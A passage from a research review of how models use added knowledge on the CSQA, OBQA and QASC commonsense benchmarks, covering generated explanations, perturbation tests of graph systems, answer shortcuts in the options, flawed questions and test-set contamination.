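| Unrelated to the question or contradicts the answer | 11% |

The examples came from 25 datasets, four from each, so the shares for CSQA, OBQA and QASC could differ. Still, only about a third of the statements worked as intended. One that did was "Cows produce milk", for a QASC question about what comes from cows. The answer is "nutritious fluid", so the model had to link milk to that description.

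For the OBQA question about what frilled sharks and angler fish are called, Crystal generated the statement that deep sea animals are found in the ocean. This statement includes the correct option but doesn't mention either fish.

### CPACE: explaining how the options differ

A true fact about one option may not help if it applies equally to the others. *Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* took up this problem with explanations that answer the question "Why P rather than Q?" (*Prompting Contrastive Explanations for Commonsense Reasoning Tasks* (2021) gives the example that peanuts and raisins differ in taste.) Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Distinguish Before Answer*, built on this idea in CPACE, which combines retrieval with writing:

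1. Find the main concepts in the question and options.
2. Retrieve ConceptNet triples and dictionary definitions for them.
3. Have BART-base, a small language model, turn this material into an explanation of how the options differ.
4. Give the question, options and explanation to a fine-tuned answering model.

For a question about where to find a magazine, the options are doctor, bookstore, market, train station and mortuary. ConceptNet lists the first four as locations for magazines, so its triples rule out only the mortuary. BART generated statements that bookstores have printed works and magazines, and that markets and train stations have no magazines. The answering model correctly chose "bookstore", but many markets and stations sell magazines, so BART had in effect picked an answer and generated false reasons to reject the others.

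BART's training probably encourages this. Chen and colleagues trained it partly on ECQA, where most explanations reveal the answer. A model that imitates them has to select an option to support as it writes.

The table shows accuracy on the CSQA development set, averaged over five runs.

| Text added | ALBERT | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.8% | 84.6% |
| Triples and definitions | 84.2% | 85.1% |
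| CPACE's explanation | 85.2% | 87.9% |
| All of CPACE's material | 88.4% | 91.7% |
| Human explanation from ECQA | 96.9% | 97.1% |

ALBERT, an older model, scored only one point higher with the explanation than with the triples and definitions the explanation was based on, while DeBERTaV3 scored 2.8 points higher. Both models scored close to 97% with the human explanations, perhaps largely because they gave away the answer.

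In a separate comparison, the team varied the input to BART and used ALBERT to answer. ALBERT scored 78.3% when BART received only the question and options, 82.4% when BART also received a prompt asking for differences, 83.5% with the retrieved facts instead of the prompt, and 85.2% with both.

On the official CSQA test, a single CPACE model scored 87.4% and an ensemble of five scored 89.8%, 1.3 and 0.4 points above KEAR's corresponding scores. CPACE scored 83.7% on QASC's development set and 86.1% on OBQA's, compared with 71.8% and 72.5% for ALBERT alone. The paper doesn't state which answering model CPACE used on these two benchmarks. If it was DeBERTaV3, much of the lead over ALBERT could come from the stronger model.

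Five students rated 100 of the CSQA explanations. The average rating was 80.3 for relevance but only 54.6 for containing factual evidence and 53.4 for helping to distinguish the options. Triples and definitions raised the last of these ratings the most, from 26.0 to 50.1.

### STaR: learning from successful explanations

The systems above separate writing from answering, even when one model does both. In *STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the model writes an explanation and an answer in one go, then learns from the explanations that ended well. With the language model GPT-J and CSQA, the process is:

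1. Show GPT-J ten solved questions with explanations, and have it explain and answer each training question.
2. Keep the explanations that led to the right answer.
3. For the other questions, reveal the right answer and ask for an explanation that leads to it. Keep these if they succeed, but remove the hint.
4. Fine-tune the original GPT-J on everything kept, then repeat the process with the new model until accuracy levels off.

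| Method | CSQA development accuracy |
|---|---|
| GPT-J, prompted to answer directly | 20.9% |
| GPT-J, prompted to explain first | 36.6% |
| GPT-J, fine-tuned to answer directly | 60.0% |
| STaR without hints | 68.8% |
| STaR with hints | 72.5% |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned to answer directly | 73.0% |

STaR brought GPT-J close to the performance of a model about 30 times its size. The 12.5-point gain over direct fine-tuning can't come from a stronger model writing the explanations, because GPT-J wrote its own. But with STaR, GPT-J also writes dozens of extra words before answering, and the paper doesn't test whether irrelevant text of the same length would help.

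The training format mattered too. When the fine-tuning prompts didn't include the solved examples, STaR scored 60.9% without hints, barely above direct fine-tuning, but still scored 69.9% with hints. The gain from the version with hints is therefore more reliable.

STaR selects an explanation if its final answer is correct, regardless of the explanation's quality. Some correct answers are lucky guesses, so poor explanations can easily enter the training data. Zelikman and colleagues list several poor explanations that reached the right answer. For a question about what someone might get from learning about science, the model wrote that learning about science would increase knowledge, so the answer was "increased knowledge". For another, it noted that squirrels are not small dogs and concluded that a small dog was barking up a tree.

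Twenty crowd workers ranked explanations for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after this training. They were 30% more likely to rank STaR's explanation above GPT-J's earlier one, and 74% more likely to prefer it to a human explanation from Rajani and colleagues' collection. The human explanations are a weak standard of comparison, since the sentence "Rivers flow trough valleys" appears more than 400 times in one version of that collection.

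### Measuring how much of the answer is passed on

Researchers can estimate the role of answer-passing by sorting explanations before they calculate the gain. *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* (2020) proposes checking whether a model can guess the answer from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation leaks the answer. The adjusted score is

½ × (average gain with leaking explanations + average gain with the others)

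Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak the answer and raise accuracy by 35 points, while the other 20 raise it by 5. The ordinary gain is 29 points, but the adjusted score is 20. For judging whether a model uses knowledge, the 5-point gain is the most informative of these numbers. (The original measure concerns how well explanations help to predict a model's own answers, but the same calculation works with the official ones.)

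An explanation that leaks the answer can still be good, since a relevant fact often points to one option. The wording can also leak the answer in ways a simple check misses. *RORA* (2024) therefore detects words that may give the answer away, creates edited versions of the explanations, and trains the evaluating model not to depend on those words.

Generated explanations can also lead a model to the wrong answer. Sun and colleagues found that explanations from models trained on two collections of human explanations for CSQA, one of which was ECQA, lowered accuracy from 57.0% to 43.9% and 44.6%. A model that has learned to rely on human explanations, which usually point to the right option, may rely just as much on a generated explanation that points to the wrong one.

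*Evaluating Large Language Models on Controlled Generation Tasks* (2023) reports better results when a stronger model, ChatGPT, writes the explanations. On ECQA questions, its explanations helped an answering model about as much as the best human ones. The prompts controlled whether ChatGPT could reveal the right option, which more directly separates the benefit of background knowledge from that of being given the answer.

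*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested a small model on 150 other commonsense questions and found that it depended far more on the stated answer than on the reasoning step just before it. The model scored 9% with the question alone and 82% when it also received a chain of reasoning that ended with the answer. Corrupting the step just before the answer left accuracy at 83%, while corrupting the final step made it collapse.

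### Does written reasoning still raise scores?

With newer models, researchers usually ask for reasoning and an answer in a single reply, which is called chain-of-thought prompting. *To CoT or not to CoT?* (2024) tested 14 models on 20 datasets and found large gains mainly in mathematics and logic, and much smaller gains elsewhere. On MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, accuracy was almost the same with and without reasoning unless the question or reply contained an equals sign. This suggests that written reasoning would add little on CSQA, though it might help more with QASC's two-fact questions.

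Those small gains may partly arise because the "direct" models they are measured against can also reason in writing. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons did nothing to prevent this. When they told 29 open-weight models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. The most accurate of the 36 models they tested gained 2.7 points from chain-of-thought over being asked for only the answer, but 16.0 points over having to answer immediately.

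A model can gain a lot from written steps without needing every one. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) adjusted a model's internal state once, just before it began a short answer. This raised LLaMA 3.1 8B's average accuracy across 25 tasks from 46% to 85%. Chain-of-thought reached 69% and used about ten times as much text. But they built each adjustment from states already known to lead to right or wrong answers to the same question, so a model couldn't use this method on a new question.

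Both 2026 results are averages over many kinds of tasks, so the effect on CSQA, OBQA or QASC could be larger or smaller. Generated knowledge is also harder to test because, according to Ariel and colleagues, users can no longer switch off reasoning in the leading commercial models. A model given no added knowledge may therefore write its own facts before answering. In that case, adding a generated statement shows only how much the statement helps beyond those facts.

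## Do the models use the knowledge they are given?

Some models clearly use the knowledge they are given, but a gain in accuracy doesn't prove that a model does. Two graph systems kept most or all of their gain on OBQA after researchers scrambled or deleted the facts, though on CSQA the same changes removed between nearly half and all of the gain. Newer language models, by contrast, often follow an added fact even when it is false.

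The basic test has four steps:

1. Train the model with true facts, then freeze its weights.
2. Record its answer to each test question.
3. Remove the facts, shuffle them, or replace them with false ones.
4. Record the answers again and compare them one by one, as well as in total.

If a model depends on the content of the facts it is given, damaging them should lower its accuracy, and its new answers should tend to match the false facts. The test needs frozen weights because retraining alone changes many answers. In *GNN is a Counter?*, two training runs of the same model averaged about 74.5% on CSQA, but only 69% of the questions were answered correctly in both. If both runs scored close to that average, about 11% of the questions were answered correctly in one run and incorrectly in the other.

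The test also needs questions that the model can't answer without the added text. *The Last Word Often Wins* recommends checking this first, because if a model does equally well without the text, damaging the text will seem to have no effect.

Other studies retrain the model with irrelevant facts to test whether the gain requires the right ones. Fu, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks* (2023), on tasks such as finding medical terms in text. K-BERT, a version of BERT that inserts graph facts into sentences, had an F1 score of 94.0 with matching facts and 93.9 with random ones, compared with 92.5 for plain BERT. Nearly the whole gain came from something other than the content of the facts. Fu and colleagues suggest that the additions acted as noise, which can make training more robust.

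*Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) includes a similar control for CSQA, in which the graph text is unrelated to the question. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) tests written reasoning on OBQA by cutting off a third of the reasoning, replacing it with dots, inserting a mistake or paraphrasing it. The paraphrase is a useful control because a model that relies on meaning should keep its answer when only the wording changes.

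### Damaging the graph

Raman, Chan and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, tested MHGRN and a simpler graph system called RN, both built on BERT-base. They trained each system with ConceptNet, froze it, and altered the whole graph in one of five ways:

- **Swapped labels:** pairs of triples exchange their relations.
- **Implausible labels:** each relation is replaced by the one that a scoring model considers least likely for those two concepts.
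- **Rewired links:** each triple's second concept is replaced by one that had no link to the first.
- **Deletion:** only ten triples remain.
- **Learned relabeling:** a program trained by reinforcement learning chooses implausible labels that keep the system's answers as accurate as possible.

For example, the original graph links "print" to "handwritten" as an antonym. After learned relabeling, the link was NotDesires, which makes no sense.

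The team measured how much meaning was lost by using a model that estimates how likely each triple is to belong in the original graph. After learned relabeling, the average fell from 0.94 to about 0.32 for CSQA and from 0.93 to about 0.25 for OBQA. Swapping labels lowered the averages only to 0.83 for CSQA and 0.86 for OBQA. Deletion hardly changed the average because the ten remaining triples were genuine, so this measure does not reflect the loss of facts.

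The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs. The CSQA scores are for the in-house test. In the second-to-last row, the graph is intact but zeros replace the vector that summarizes it.

| Graph given to the frozen system | CSQA, RN | CSQA, MHGRN | OBQA, RN | OBQA, MHGRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.9% | 57.2% | 66.8% | 68.0% |
| Swapped labels | 53.4% | 53.4% | 67.0% | 67.3% |
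| Implausible labels | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Rewired links | 53.4% | 52.2% | 66.6% | 67.0% |
| Ten triples left | 52.2% | 51.0% | 66.8% | 67.6% |
| Learned relabeling | 55.2% | 55.5% | 67.3% | 67.7% |
| Zeros instead of a graph summary | 53.1% | 54.0% | 64.8% | 66.4% |
| *BERT trained without a graph* | 53.4% | 53.4% | 62.0% | 62.0% |

On CSQA, the four simple changes wiped out the gain, so both systems did depend on the original labels and links. Learned relabeling preserved some of it. The share of the gain that survives is

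(accuracy with altered facts − unaided accuracy) / (accuracy with true facts − unaided accuracy)

With the nonsensical graph, RN keeps (55.2 − 53.4) / (56.9 − 53.4), or just over half, of its gain, and the share for MHGRN is similar. But the program was rewarded for keeping the answers accurate, so it could search for wrong labels that happened to work with the frozen system. Some nonsensical graphs preserve half the gain, but most such graphs probably would not.

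On OBQA, the changes made almost no difference. Deleting all but ten triples lowered MHGRN's score by 0.4 points, or two questions out of 500, and left RN's unchanged. With no information from the graph (the row of zeros), RN scored 2.8 points and MHGRN 4.4 points above the BERT model trained without a graph. Well over half of the OBQA gain therefore came from something other than the facts available during the test. Training alongside a graph network may have improved the BERT part of the system, or the runs without a graph may have scored low by chance.

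Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths that MHGRN weighted most heavily on questions it had answered correctly. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph averaged only 0.08 for usefulness on CSQA and 0.11 on OBQA. The raters agreed only slightly with one another, and the sample included paths to wrong options, which are less likely to look useful. Even so, a heavily weighted path is poor evidence that the system used it to reach its answer.

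### A model that only counts links

*GNN is a Counter?* investigates how little of the graph a system needs. The researchers trained KagNet, MHGRN and QA-GNN with a penalty that removes unnecessary weights. The systems needed the part that encodes the types of links and nodes, but not the vectors that represent the meanings of the concepts.

The team then built Graph Soft Counter (GSC), which has about 3,000 trainable parameters in its graph component, compared with 2.8 million in QA-GNN's. GSC receives the links, their relation types, and the type of node at each end, such as a question concept or an answer concept. It receives no names or vectors for the concepts, so its graph component can't distinguish a dog from a piano. For each option, it works as follows:

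1. A small network turns each link into a number between 0 and 1, based only on the types.
2. Each node adds up the numbers on its incoming links.
3. Each link's number increases by the total of the node it comes from, and the nodes add up their incoming links again.
4. The final total at the node for the text is added to RoBERTa's score for the option.

The question about a treat for a dog shows what this can and can't do. Suppose that the graph contains only the text, "dog" and one option, with links in both directions. The links between the text and "dog" are worth 0.2, those between the text and the option 0.3, and a "desires" link 0.6. With the option "bone", the first totals are 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 for "dog" and 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9 for "bone". The text node's final total is then

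(0.2 + 0.8) + (0.3 + 0.9) = 2.2

"Salad" has no "desires" link, so its total is (0.2 + 0.2) + (0.3 + 0.3) = 1.0. "Petted", "affection" and "lots of attention" have the same link as "bone", so they would also get 2.2. The count can rule out "salad", but RoBERTa has to choose among the other four.

Despite this limitation, GSC outperformed the full graph networks:

| System | CSQA in-house test, RoBERTa-large | OBQA, RoBERTa-large | OBQA, AristoRoBERTa |
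|---|---|---|---|
| No graph | 68.7% | 64.8% | 78.4% |
| QA-GNN | 73.4% | 67.8% | 82.8% |
| GSC | 74.5% | 70.3% | 86.7% |

On the official CSQA test, GSC scored 76.2% and QA-GNN 76.1%, a difference of about one question. An even simpler model, which counts how often each type of link occurs and feeds the counts to a small network, scored 74.1% on the in-house test.

GSC also did best when its graph contained only concepts mentioned in the question and the answer option. Adding other concepts, up to a limit of 256, lowered its accuracy to 73.9%. These systems therefore don't seem to need chains of facts that pass through an unmentioned concept, although people usually call their calculations reasoning because of such chains.

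These results show that a system can gain this much on CSQA or OBQA just by counting typed links and adding the result to a language model's score. They don't prove that QA-GNN only counts, because two systems can reach similar scores in different ways. The counter still uses knowledge, since a "desires" link between a dog and a bone is a fact about dogs.

### How much more do human explanations add?

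If models make poor use of retrieved facts, testing them with better facts might show how much they could still improve. Bian and colleagues wrote out ConceptNet paths as sentences, using templates, automatic paraphrases and matching sentences from Wikipedia. They compared this text with explanations that Rajani and colleagues collected from people. The table shows CSQA accuracy for three of the language models.

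| Text added to the question | XLNet | RoBERTa | ALBERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.9% | 76.2% | 78.6% |
| Retrieved facts | 80.3% | 80.8% | 83.3% |
| Human explanations | 85.1% | 84.7% | 83.7% |

Bian and colleagues base their conclusion about unused knowledge on the gap between the last two rows. Compared with retrieved facts, the human explanations added 4.8 points for XLNet and 3.9 for RoBERTa, but only 0.4 for ALBERT, which scored highest of the three with retrieved facts. If ALBERT's result is typical of stronger models, these explanations would help such models little more than retrieved facts do.

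However, accuracy with these explanations is not a reliable upper limit. Some explanations give away the answer, which makes the potential gain look too large. All three examples in the paper name the right option, such as "confession involves talking" for a question about what people could do that involves talking. The potential gain can also look too small, because other explanations contain little knowledge. In the CPACE experiments, an ALBERT model given ECQA's explanations came close to 97%. The apparent room for improvement therefore depends heavily on which explanations researchers treat as ideal.

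The errors suggest that finding the right facts was a bigger problem than using them. Of 50 errors by the XLNet model, 21 involved facts that supported a wrong option as well as the right one. For a question about what airplanes do as they arrive at the gate, the system retrieved both "airplanes can slow down" and "airplanes can speed up". Another 15 errors involved distracting facts, and in 13 the system found nothing relevant. With template sentences, XLNet's score fell from 77.5% with paths of up to two links to 68.6% with paths of up to three, slightly below its score without any facts.

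### Are the retrieved facts sufficient?

A model can't combine facts into an answer if the facts don't support one. For *CIKQA*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2023) therefore asked people to judge whether automatically retrieved facts were accurate and sufficient to answer the question. Their benchmark has 14,599 two-option questions from four sources, including 598 from CSQA. Five people judged each set of facts, and at least four had to approve it.

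Only 20.6% of the questions, and 9.9% (59) of those from CSQA, had sufficient facts. The facts came from ConceptNet and two other graphs, and the strict voting rule may have excluded some useful sets of facts. Still, a retrieval system for CSQA may often supply facts that are related to a question but far from enough to answer it.

The team then tested Bian and colleagues' method of writing facts as text, using BERT-base. It raised accuracy by 4.2 points on all the questions and by 15.3 points when the model was trained and tested only on questions with sufficient facts. This is evidence that the model used the content, since the facts helped much more when they were good. If the 20.6% of questions with sufficient facts gained 15.3 points in the full test too, they would account for about 3.2 of the 4.2 points. (This is a rough estimate, because the two results come from differently trained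 models.)

The same method was much worse at detecting whether its facts were sufficient. It was right 65% of the time on an evenly balanced test, where guessing would score 50%. A model that can't detect inadequate facts has little basis for choosing when to rely on its own knowledge instead.

The knowledge a model already has can be considerable. Cui and colleagues examined BERT without added facts by looking at its attention weights, which control how much each word draws on the others. BERT-base has 144 sets of these weights, called heads. For each head, they checked whether the answer was linked most strongly to the question concept, such as "bird", or to some other word in the question.

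BERT's average attention head favored the question concept 12.4% of the time before fine-tuning on CSQA and 17.4% afterward, compared with 10.5% for random weights. The best head went from 46.8% to 49.2%. Accuracy was also higher when the links were stronger. Part of the difference from random weights may reflect a general preference for important nouns, since random weights treat "the" and "bird" alike. But the correlation with accuracy suggests that BERT uses some of these associations to answer. A retrieved triple may therefore repeat something the model already represents, and removing it may change nothing.

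### Can a model use a damaged graph sensibly?

One defense of the graph systems is that connections can be informative even when their labels are wrong. A link between "dog" and "bone" shows that the concepts are related, whether its label is "desires" or "is located at". This could help explain why learned relabeling, which left the connections intact, preserved half the gain on CSQA. But connections alone were not enough on CSQA, since swapping labels without changing any connections eliminated the gain. The defense also doesn't explain the OBQA results, where even rewiring or deleting the connections made almost no difference.

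A second defense is that ignoring bad facts is a strength. Raman and colleagues themselves note that robustness to errors is useful when a clean graph is impractical to obtain. A model that knows dogs like bones should keep its answer when the graph has an absurd label. But then stable accuracy can't be evidence that the model used the graph. To show that it did, researchers would need to find that the true facts correct answers the model gets wrong without them.

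Results for fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa may not apply to current models. The graph systems built on them processed facts in a separate network, so they could learn to give that network little influence. A newer language model usually receives facts in its prompt and processes them together with the question.

### Irrelevant and false text in newer models

*Breaking Focus* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested newer models by adding irrelevant but coherent text to questions from four benchmarks, including CSQA and OBQA. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 89.0% to 27.7% on CSQA and from 95.0% to 37.5% on OBQA. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 87.3% to 34.5% on CSQA and from 95.3% to 52.9% on OBQA.

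These figures exaggerate the effect of ordinary irrelevant text. One language model repeatedly rewrote each question to steer another toward a wrong option, searching for versions that the target model always got wrong. A classifier also selected questions that were likely to be easy to disrupt. On a sample from the four benchmarks, seven models averaged 84.3% on the original questions and 77.4% after a single attempt to add distracting text, without a search. Just making the questions longer lowered the average to 75.7%. Telling the models to focus on the essential information barely helped with the hardest versions.

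False facts can have a larger effect. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) wrote pairs of misleading statements for 959 questions about specific people, places and dates. For a question about California's minimum wage in 2015, for example, one statement could correctly give the 2016 wage and the other could falsely give that amount for 2015, so that both support the same wrong option.

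The team tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and counted only questions that each model had answered correctly without added text. The false statement made them switch to the matching wrong option 75.4% of the time, and the true statement about the wrong case did so 29.3% of the time. When the correct fact was also in the prompt, these rates fell to 21.0% and 0.9%. The false statement then misled the models 38.1% of the time when it came before the correct fact and 3.9% when it came after.

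These models clearly use the text they receive, but the false statement names the wrong option, so a model only has to copy it, not combine facts. The questions also differ from those in CSQA, OBQA and QASC. A model may have learned that dogs like bones more firmly than it learned a state's minimum wage, which would make it harder to mislead about dogs.

Larger models may also resist false text better when they can check it. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, models with 3 to 7 billion parameters followed a false final answer placed after correct reasoning in 63% to 100% of cases. The rate was 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter model. The questions were math problems, so a model could find the error by checking the answer against the reasoning, but it could not check a false fact about the minimum wage this way.

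### Comparing answers with true and altered facts

Comparing individual answers gives more information than the change in total accuracy. One QASC question asks what differential heating of air can be harnessed for. The true facts are that it produces wind and that wind is used for producing electricity. Researchers could replace the second fact with "Wind is used for preventing erosion", which supports the wrong option "erosion prevention".

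The table gives invented results for 200 questions altered in this way and answered by the same frozen model.

| With true facts | With altered facts | Questions | What the result supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 140 | The model did not depend on the replaced fact. It may already have known the answer or rejected the false fact. |
| Right | Wrong | 30 | The replaced fact mattered. If the model now chooses the option that the false fact supports, it probably used the fact's content. |
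| Wrong | Right | 10 | The true fact may have distracted the model, or the answer may change easily with the wording. |
| Wrong | Wrong | 20 | The true facts were not enough for this model. If its wrong answer changes to match the false fact, it still used the content. |

Accuracy falls from 85% to 75%, a net loss of 20 correct answers, because 30 answers change from right to wrong and 10 from wrong to right. The 30 new errors are the most informative. Each QASC question has seven wrong options, so if the altered text had merely confused the model, it would have chosen the option that the false fact supports in only about four of those errors. If it chose that option in 24 of them, it must have been responding to the fact.

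The 140 questions in the first row need to be run again without any facts. If the model still gets 130 of them right, those 130 show little about how it uses knowledge. In the other ten, something in the input other than the replaced fact helped, perhaps the unchanged first fact.

Even the 24 errors could come from matching "preventing erosion" to "erosion prevention". To test whether the model combines the two facts, researchers could keep the fact about electricity and change the other to "Differential heating of air produces dust". The facts would no longer connect heating to electricity, but they would still contain the words that match the right option. If the model can't answer the question without the facts, still choosing "electricity production" would suggest that it is matching words, while changing its answer would suggest that it needs the connection.

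## Can a model score well from cues in the options or leaked answers?

Cues in the options and leaked answers can each produce a high score. In 2018, a simple network that never saw OBQA's questions chose the right option 49.6% of the time, about twice the 25% expected from guessing. In 2026, researchers found a language model that could write out most of OBQA's test set, including the answers. Cues in the options help less on CSQA and QASC. Researchers have also found fewer signs of leaks for these two benchmarks, but they have searched less thoroughly.

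### Answering without seeing the question

In a choice-only test, a model sees the options but not the question. Mihaylov and colleagues trained a network this way to recognize plausible answers, and it scored 49.6%. When their network could also read the question, it scored 50.2%, which is only about three more right answers out of 500.

One OBQA question asks what is happening when food is reduced in the stomach. Three of the options use "digest" in some other sense, such as digesting what a person said or the magazine *Reader's Digest*. The fourth, that nutrients are being deconstructed, is the only option about biology, so a person could pick it without reading the question.

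Length is another possible cue. Across the whole dataset, the right answer is the longest option in 18.6% of questions but the shortest in only 3.6%, so a model that avoided the shortest option would seldom miss the right answer. (Both shares are below 25%, probably because options often tie for length.)

QASC is harder to answer from cues in the options. Khot and colleagues tested an odd-one-out model, which picks the option that differs from the others. It scored 18.0%, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Most of QASC's wrong options are right answers to other questions, so they look like right answers.

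The two scores are easier to compare after a correction for guessing. If cues settle a share s of the questions and the model guesses among k options on the rest, its accuracy is

s + (1 − s) / k

Solving for s gives about 33% for the OBQA network and 6% for the QASC model. These figures are rough, because a cue can make an answer more likely without fully determining it, and the two models work differently.

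### Shortcut or inferred question?

When a strong model answers correctly without seeing the question, it may have worked out the likely question from the options and answered that, rather than used a shortcut. *BenchMarker* gives the example of a soda can listed with Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. A model could take a shortcut and choose the can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the can on that basis.

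The team separated the two cases as follows:

1. Give the options alone to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Ask each model to reason step by step, choose an answer and guess the question.
2. Have a judge, also a language model, compare the guessed question with the real one.
3. Count a shortcut if the answer is right but the guessed question doesn't match.
4. Use the majority verdict of the three models.

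The table shows how common this and two other flaws were in samples of up to 1,000 questions per benchmark. The last two columns are explained below.

| Benchmark | Right from the options alone | Shortcut | Found online | Two or more writing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 14% | 4% | 6% | 96% |
| OBQA | 51% | 21% | 4% | 90% |
| QASC | 13% | 4% | 6% | 97% |

On OBQA, the models could answer about half of the questions from the options alone, but *BenchMarker* attributes only 21% to shortcuts. For most of the other questions they answered this way, the models had correctly guessed the question without seeing it. CSQA and QASC have few shortcuts by this measure.

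CSQA's 14% is below the 20% expected from guessing, probably because of the voting rule. If at least two of the three models must be right, three independent guessers would succeed on only about 10% of CSQA questions, 16% of OBQA questions and 4% of QASC questions. The rule also lowers the shortcut figures. Individually, the three models used shortcuts on 22% to 32% of OBQA questions.

The judge, GPT-5, is fairly reliable. It agreed with human labels on 82% of 271 test cases, compared with 64% for always answering "no shortcut". However, the method can't distinguish inferring a question from remembering it. A model that had memorized OBQA could recognize the four options, recall the question and pass the check. Models may have remembered some of the 30% of OBQA questions that they apparently inferred.

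Shortcuts could still be harmless if models ignore them when they can read the question, so the team gave the full questions to ten models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Cohere and averaged their accuracy. The models scored slightly lower on questions with shortcuts than on the rest: 0.70 against 0.78 on CSQA, 0.86 against 0.87 on OBQA, and 0.55 against 0.61 on QASC.

The result changes if every question that models can answer from the options counts as flawed. Accuracy was higher on these questions than on the others, at 0.84 against 0.77 on CSQA, 0.90 against 0.84 on OBQA and 0.76 against 0.58 on QASC. Questions that models can reconstruct from the options are probably about familiar things, which would make them easy anyway.

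These ten models answered without fine-tuning. Fine-tuned models' scores could depend more on shortcuts, as the score of Mihaylov and colleagues' network did.

Added facts can also give away the answer, as many of ECQA's explanations do. Researchers could test for this by giving a model the options and the facts but not the question.

### Badly written questions and low scores

Faults in a question can also make a score too low. *BenchMarker* checks each question against 19 rules that educators use when writing exams, such as that a question should have exactly one best answer and plausible distractors. In education, a question that breaks two or more rules counts as unacceptable.

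By that standard, at least 90% of the questions in each of the three datasets are unacceptable. This is less serious than it sounds, because a question can break the rules and still be clear. One rule requires the question to state the whole problem, and another forbids options that complete an unfinished sentence. The OBQA question that begins "The moon's surface" appears to break both, although it is easy to understand.

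Other errors are more serious. One five-option question asks where a person could get something made of wool that can't be worn. Both "fabric store" and "clothing factory" are reasonable answers, so a model with the relevant knowledge can still be marked wrong.

The ten models did better on questions with at most one writing error:

| Benchmark | Two or more errors | At most one error | Share with at most one error |
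|---|---|---|---|
| CSQA | 0.77 | 0.89 | 4% |
| OBQA | 0.86 | 0.92 | 10% |
| QASC | 0.60 | 0.70 | 3% |

A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks knowledge or can't combine facts, because some of its errors may be reasonable answers to unclear questions. If writing errors caused the whole difference in the table, better-written questions would raise these models' scores by about 6 to 12 points.

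The true effect could be smaller. Only about 40 CSQA, 50 OBQA and 30 QASC questions have at most one writing error, and well-written questions may also be about easier subjects. The judges used to detect writing errors are also imperfect. The best single judge agreed with human labels 82% of the time, compared with 74% for always answering "no error".

*BenchMarker* also reports that writing errors affect how models rank. Across all 12 benchmarks in the audit, dropping the questions with two or more errors moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth. Dropping the same number of questions at random changed the order less. But removing the badly written questions also removes nearly all of CSQA, OBQA and QASC and leaves mostly questions from student exams, so the new order may partly reflect which models are best at exam subjects.

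Making a benchmark harder can add errors of this kind. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with extra distractors written by language models. One of its questions asks how an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but the distractors include "does not change", which means the same thing. The share of questions with more than one right answer rose from 10% in MMLU to 22% in MMLU-Pro, according to the automated judge. Accuracy fell, as intended, but partly because models were marked wrong for choosing other right answers.

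Faulty questions leave a knowledge-enhanced model less room to improve. If a question about wool has two reasonable answers, no fact about wool can show which one the question writer preferred.

### How many questions are online?

Language models learn from web pages, so a question that is online may have been in their training data. To check for this, *BenchMarker* searches Google for each question and its correct answer. GPT-5 then judges whether the question appears in the results, exactly or almost exactly. A page that only contains the relevant fact doesn't count.

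The search found 4% to 6% of the questions in the three datasets online, and the ten models scored no higher on these than on the rest. Their average accuracy was 0.74 on the CSQA questions found online and 0.78 on the others. On OBQA it was 0.86 and 0.87, and on QASC 0.59 and 0.60. On MMLU, accuracy was higher on the questions found online (0.85) than on the others (0.75), as would be expected from contamination.

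The three small differences don't show that leaks are harmless. The online group for OBQA contains only about 20 questions. The detector also misses many questions that are online, partly because Google's API returns fewer results than its public search page.

The detector agreed with human searches on 71% of 229 questions. Its published scores imply that people found 123 of the questions online, including 54 of the 148 that the detector marked as absent. The sample included exam questions, which are common on study websites, so the error rate for CSQA, OBQA and QASC may be lower. Even so, some questions labeled "not found" are probably online, which would hide part of any difference in accuracy between them and the questions labeled as found.

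Another method is to search the kind of text that developers use for training. In *INFINI-GRAM MINI*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a search engine for 46 terabytes of such text. They split each test question into overlapping 50-character pieces and counted the question as contaminated if at least 80% of the pieces appeared verbatim in the collection.

| Text collection | OBQA | CSQA |
|---|---|---|
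| The Pile (text up to 2020) | 10.8% | 0.1% |
| DCLM-baseline (up to 2022) | 15.6% | 1.0% |
| Common Crawl, release 2025-05 | 14.6% | 0.1% |
| Common Crawl, release 2025-08 | 30.2% | 0.1% |

OBQA's test questions were far more common in these collections than CSQA's, possibly because the answers to CSQA's official test are not public, so people have less reason to copy the questions onto websites. The team did not check QASC.

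These figures are for the question text only, so a matching page in a model's training data may not include the answer. However, on the 24 benchmarks the team checked, 58% to 83% of the contaminated questions, depending on the collection, appeared with the right answer in the benchmark's own wording. Short questions can also match by accident, as the CSQA question "Where do you buy vegetables?" did in an unrelated conversation. But exact matching misses copies with changes as small as a different capital letter.

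Research papers are one source of these copies. One OBQA test question asks which animal a red-tailed hawk looking for prey is most likely to swoop down on, and the answer is a gecko. The Pile contains this question and its answer because a research paper used them as an example. The paper, whose text matches Banerjee and colleagues' study of how to retrieve facts for OBQA, also gives the core fact, that hawks eat lizards.

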